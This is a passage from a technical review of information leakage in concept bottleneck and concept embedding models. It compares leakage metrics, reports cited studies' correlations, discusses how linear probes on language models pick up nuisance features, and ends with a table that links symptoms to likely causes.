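CAS is perfect even though the scene can always be read from the second number. This is because homogeneity falls when a cluster mixes labels, but not when one label is spread over several clusters. If the sizes are reversed, so that black-winged birds are at (1, 3) and (1, −3), two clusters divide the birds by scene and have a homogeneity of 0. Homogeneity is 0.5 with three clusters and 1 with four, so the average drops to 0.5, although the embeddings contain the same information as before. CAS therefore measures whether the concept is the main source of variation in an embedding, not whether it is the only one. This could explain why RECEM has a better CAS than a CEM on CUB but a worse OIS.

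### How well the scores track leakage

Almudévar and colleagues checked some of these scores against their probe. For each dataset, they ranked the models by how much the codes revealed about label-relevant nuisances and compared this ranking with the one from each score. They also tested centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely similarities between codes match similarities between concept labels. Models that leaked more tended to have a higher OIS and lower DCI and CKA. The table gives the strength of each rank correlation.

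| Dataset | OIS | DCI disentanglement | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Shapes3D | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| CUB | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| AwA2 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

OIS and CKA were fairly consistent. DCI was weaker on four datasets but almost perfect on AwA2, where OIS did worst. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using OIS and CKA to choose a penalty's strength when the nuisances are unlabelled.

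That advice needs some caution. Each correlation uses at most nine models, and three of these are the minimal CBM at different penalty strengths. The minimal CBM had the least leakage and generally the best scores, so its difference from the other models may account for much of the correlation. On CUB, the models' leakage ratios differ by only about two percentage points, with uncertainties of around one point each, so their true order is unclear.

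### Measuring leakage as excess information

Parisini and colleagues turned their definition of leakage into two scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the learned concept, cᵢ its true label and y the class. Suppose there are two equally common species, and the true wing colour provides 0.53 bits about which one a bird is. If the learned "black wing" score provides 0.80 bits, CTL is 0.27. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same subtraction to the information that two concepts share. Both scores estimate information from the distances between neighbouring data points, which avoids training networks.

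Unlike OIS, CTL and ICL were both close to zero for hard CBMs. Parisini and colleagues also trained CBMs with different amounts of leakage on eight datasets and compared each measure with the intervention score. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL, and from −0.06 to 0.82 for OIS. On CUB, it was 0.72 for CTL and 0.44 for OIS.

These results are less favourable to OIS than those of Almudévar and colleagues, but one study compared it with a probe for unlabelled factors and the other with the effect of corrections. A user who wants reliable interventions has more reason to choose CTL. Neither CTL nor ICL can replace a background probe, because the definition behind them does not cover scenery that predicts no class or concept.

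### What the information measures found in CEMs

Estimates of mutual information have a bias that depends on the length of the vectors, so subtracting a value for a yes-or-no label from one for a 16-number embedding would be misleading. For CEMs, Parisini and colleagues therefore dropped the subtraction and compared models with one another. They report three findings:

- CEMs were more accurate when their embeddings contained more information about the class. Concept accuracy did not track class accuracy. They conclude that CEMs rely heavily on leakage for their performance.
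- Stronger concept supervision made each embedding more informative about its own concept, but also about the others. Meanwhile, leakage in the concept probabilities fell, so a test that examines only the probabilities would miss the problem.
- In some CEMs, the vector matching the true label contained more information about the class than the other vector did. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. It appeared on CUB and a small synthetic dataset but not on three other datasets, and it was strongest in models trained with frequent random interventions.

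The second finding is harder to interpret without the subtraction. When concepts are correlated, an embedding that gets better at predicting its own concept should also get better at predicting the others, and that part of the improvement is not leakage.

Alignment leakage can raise accuracy in the intervention test for reasons unrelated to the concept's meaning, because a correct intervention selects the vector with more information about the class. RECEM trains with random interventions at a rate of 25%, so its strong response to corrections may partly reflect this effect.

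### Evidence from language-model probes

Klein studies the same problem in text and explains with a short calculation why accuracy cannot detect it. Let T be 1 for a black wing and 0 for a white one, and let N be 1 for a forest and 0 otherwise. The score T + 0.5N is then 1 or 1.5 for black wings and 0 or 0.5 for white ones. It ranks every black wing above every white one, as T alone does, so both scores have an AUC of 1, but only T + 0.5N changes with the scene.

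Klein trained linear probes to read a concept from the internal activations of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the training data, the concept and a nuisance feature agreed 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Klein then used texts edited to change only the nuisance feature. People wrote the edits for restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the rest. Two language models filtered out bad edits. The table shows how far the edits moved the concept score at 90% agreement, as a share of the gap between the concept's two values. It includes only probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one.

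| Concept | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Equally accurate probes could differ several-fold in how sensitive they were to the nuisance feature. Across settings, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, so choosing the most accurate probe does not reliably give a less sensitive one.

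The correlation in the training data was the main cause. At 50% agreement, the net shift was at most 0.08 in either direction, except in the restaurant reviews. First-person wording is unrelated to sentiment in ordinary reviews, but when the training data linked the two, probes came to depend on that wording at least as much as on negation.

Overlap inside the language model also contributed to the sensitivity. In the restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food were closely aligned, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, and some sensitivity to food remained even at 50% agreement. The alignment roughly predicted how sensitive a simple probe would be.

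The calculation about T and N applies to concept embeddings without change. So does a method Klein used to choose between probes, which ranks them by their accuracy on examples where concept and nuisance disagree. It requires nuisance labels but no edited inputs. Among the standard probes for occupation in Qwen, choosing this way reduced gender sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13 with almost no loss of accuracy. A developer could compare bird models in the same way, using black-winged birds at sea and white-winged birds in forests. The developer would still need to check ordinary accuracy, because a score based only on the background, with its usual association reversed, would be perfect on those photographs.

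These effect sizes may not carry over to CEMs. Klein used linear probes to read single scores from frozen models, while a CEM trains its own features and passes long vectors to a classifier. A CEM therefore has more ways to store a nuisance, but its training can also reduce the overlap between features, which a probe on a frozen model cannot do.

### From symptoms to causes

Parisini and colleagues varied one suspected cause of leakage at a time, so their experiments help with diagnosis. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear classifier for a non-linear task increased it in seven of nine. Weak concept supervision and overly expressive concept representations also increased leakage. The table combines these results with the failures described in earlier sections.

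| Symptom | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The nuisance code contains no background | The decoder can rebuild its target from the concept embeddings alone, the image network has dropped the background, or an adversary has removed scenery that predicts the class | Probe the shared features for the background. Shuffle the nuisance codes between photographs and see whether reconstruction gets worse |
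| The concept embeddings reveal more about the background than the concept labels do | No loss limits what the embeddings contain, and the background helps to predict the class or the concept | Retrain on birds pasted onto random scenes. If the leak remains, training correlation was not the only cause, and the embeddings need a direct limit |
| Concept accuracy falls as the penalties get stronger | A dependence penalty is acting on a concept and a background that really are correlated, or the penalties are distorting the shared features | Measure concept accuracy separately where concept and background match and where they do not. A fall only on matching photographs suggests that the model has stopped using a shortcut |
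| Correcting concepts has no effect | The classifier relies on a side channel, or on image information that stays in the embeddings after a correction | Give the classifier another photograph's concepts. If accuracy barely falls, it is not using them |
| Correcting concepts lowers accuracy | The concept scores contain extra information because the concept list is incomplete, the classifier is too simple or the concept loss is too weak | Train a linear and a flexible classifier on the true concepts. If only the flexible one does well, the linear one is too simple. If neither does, the list is incomplete |
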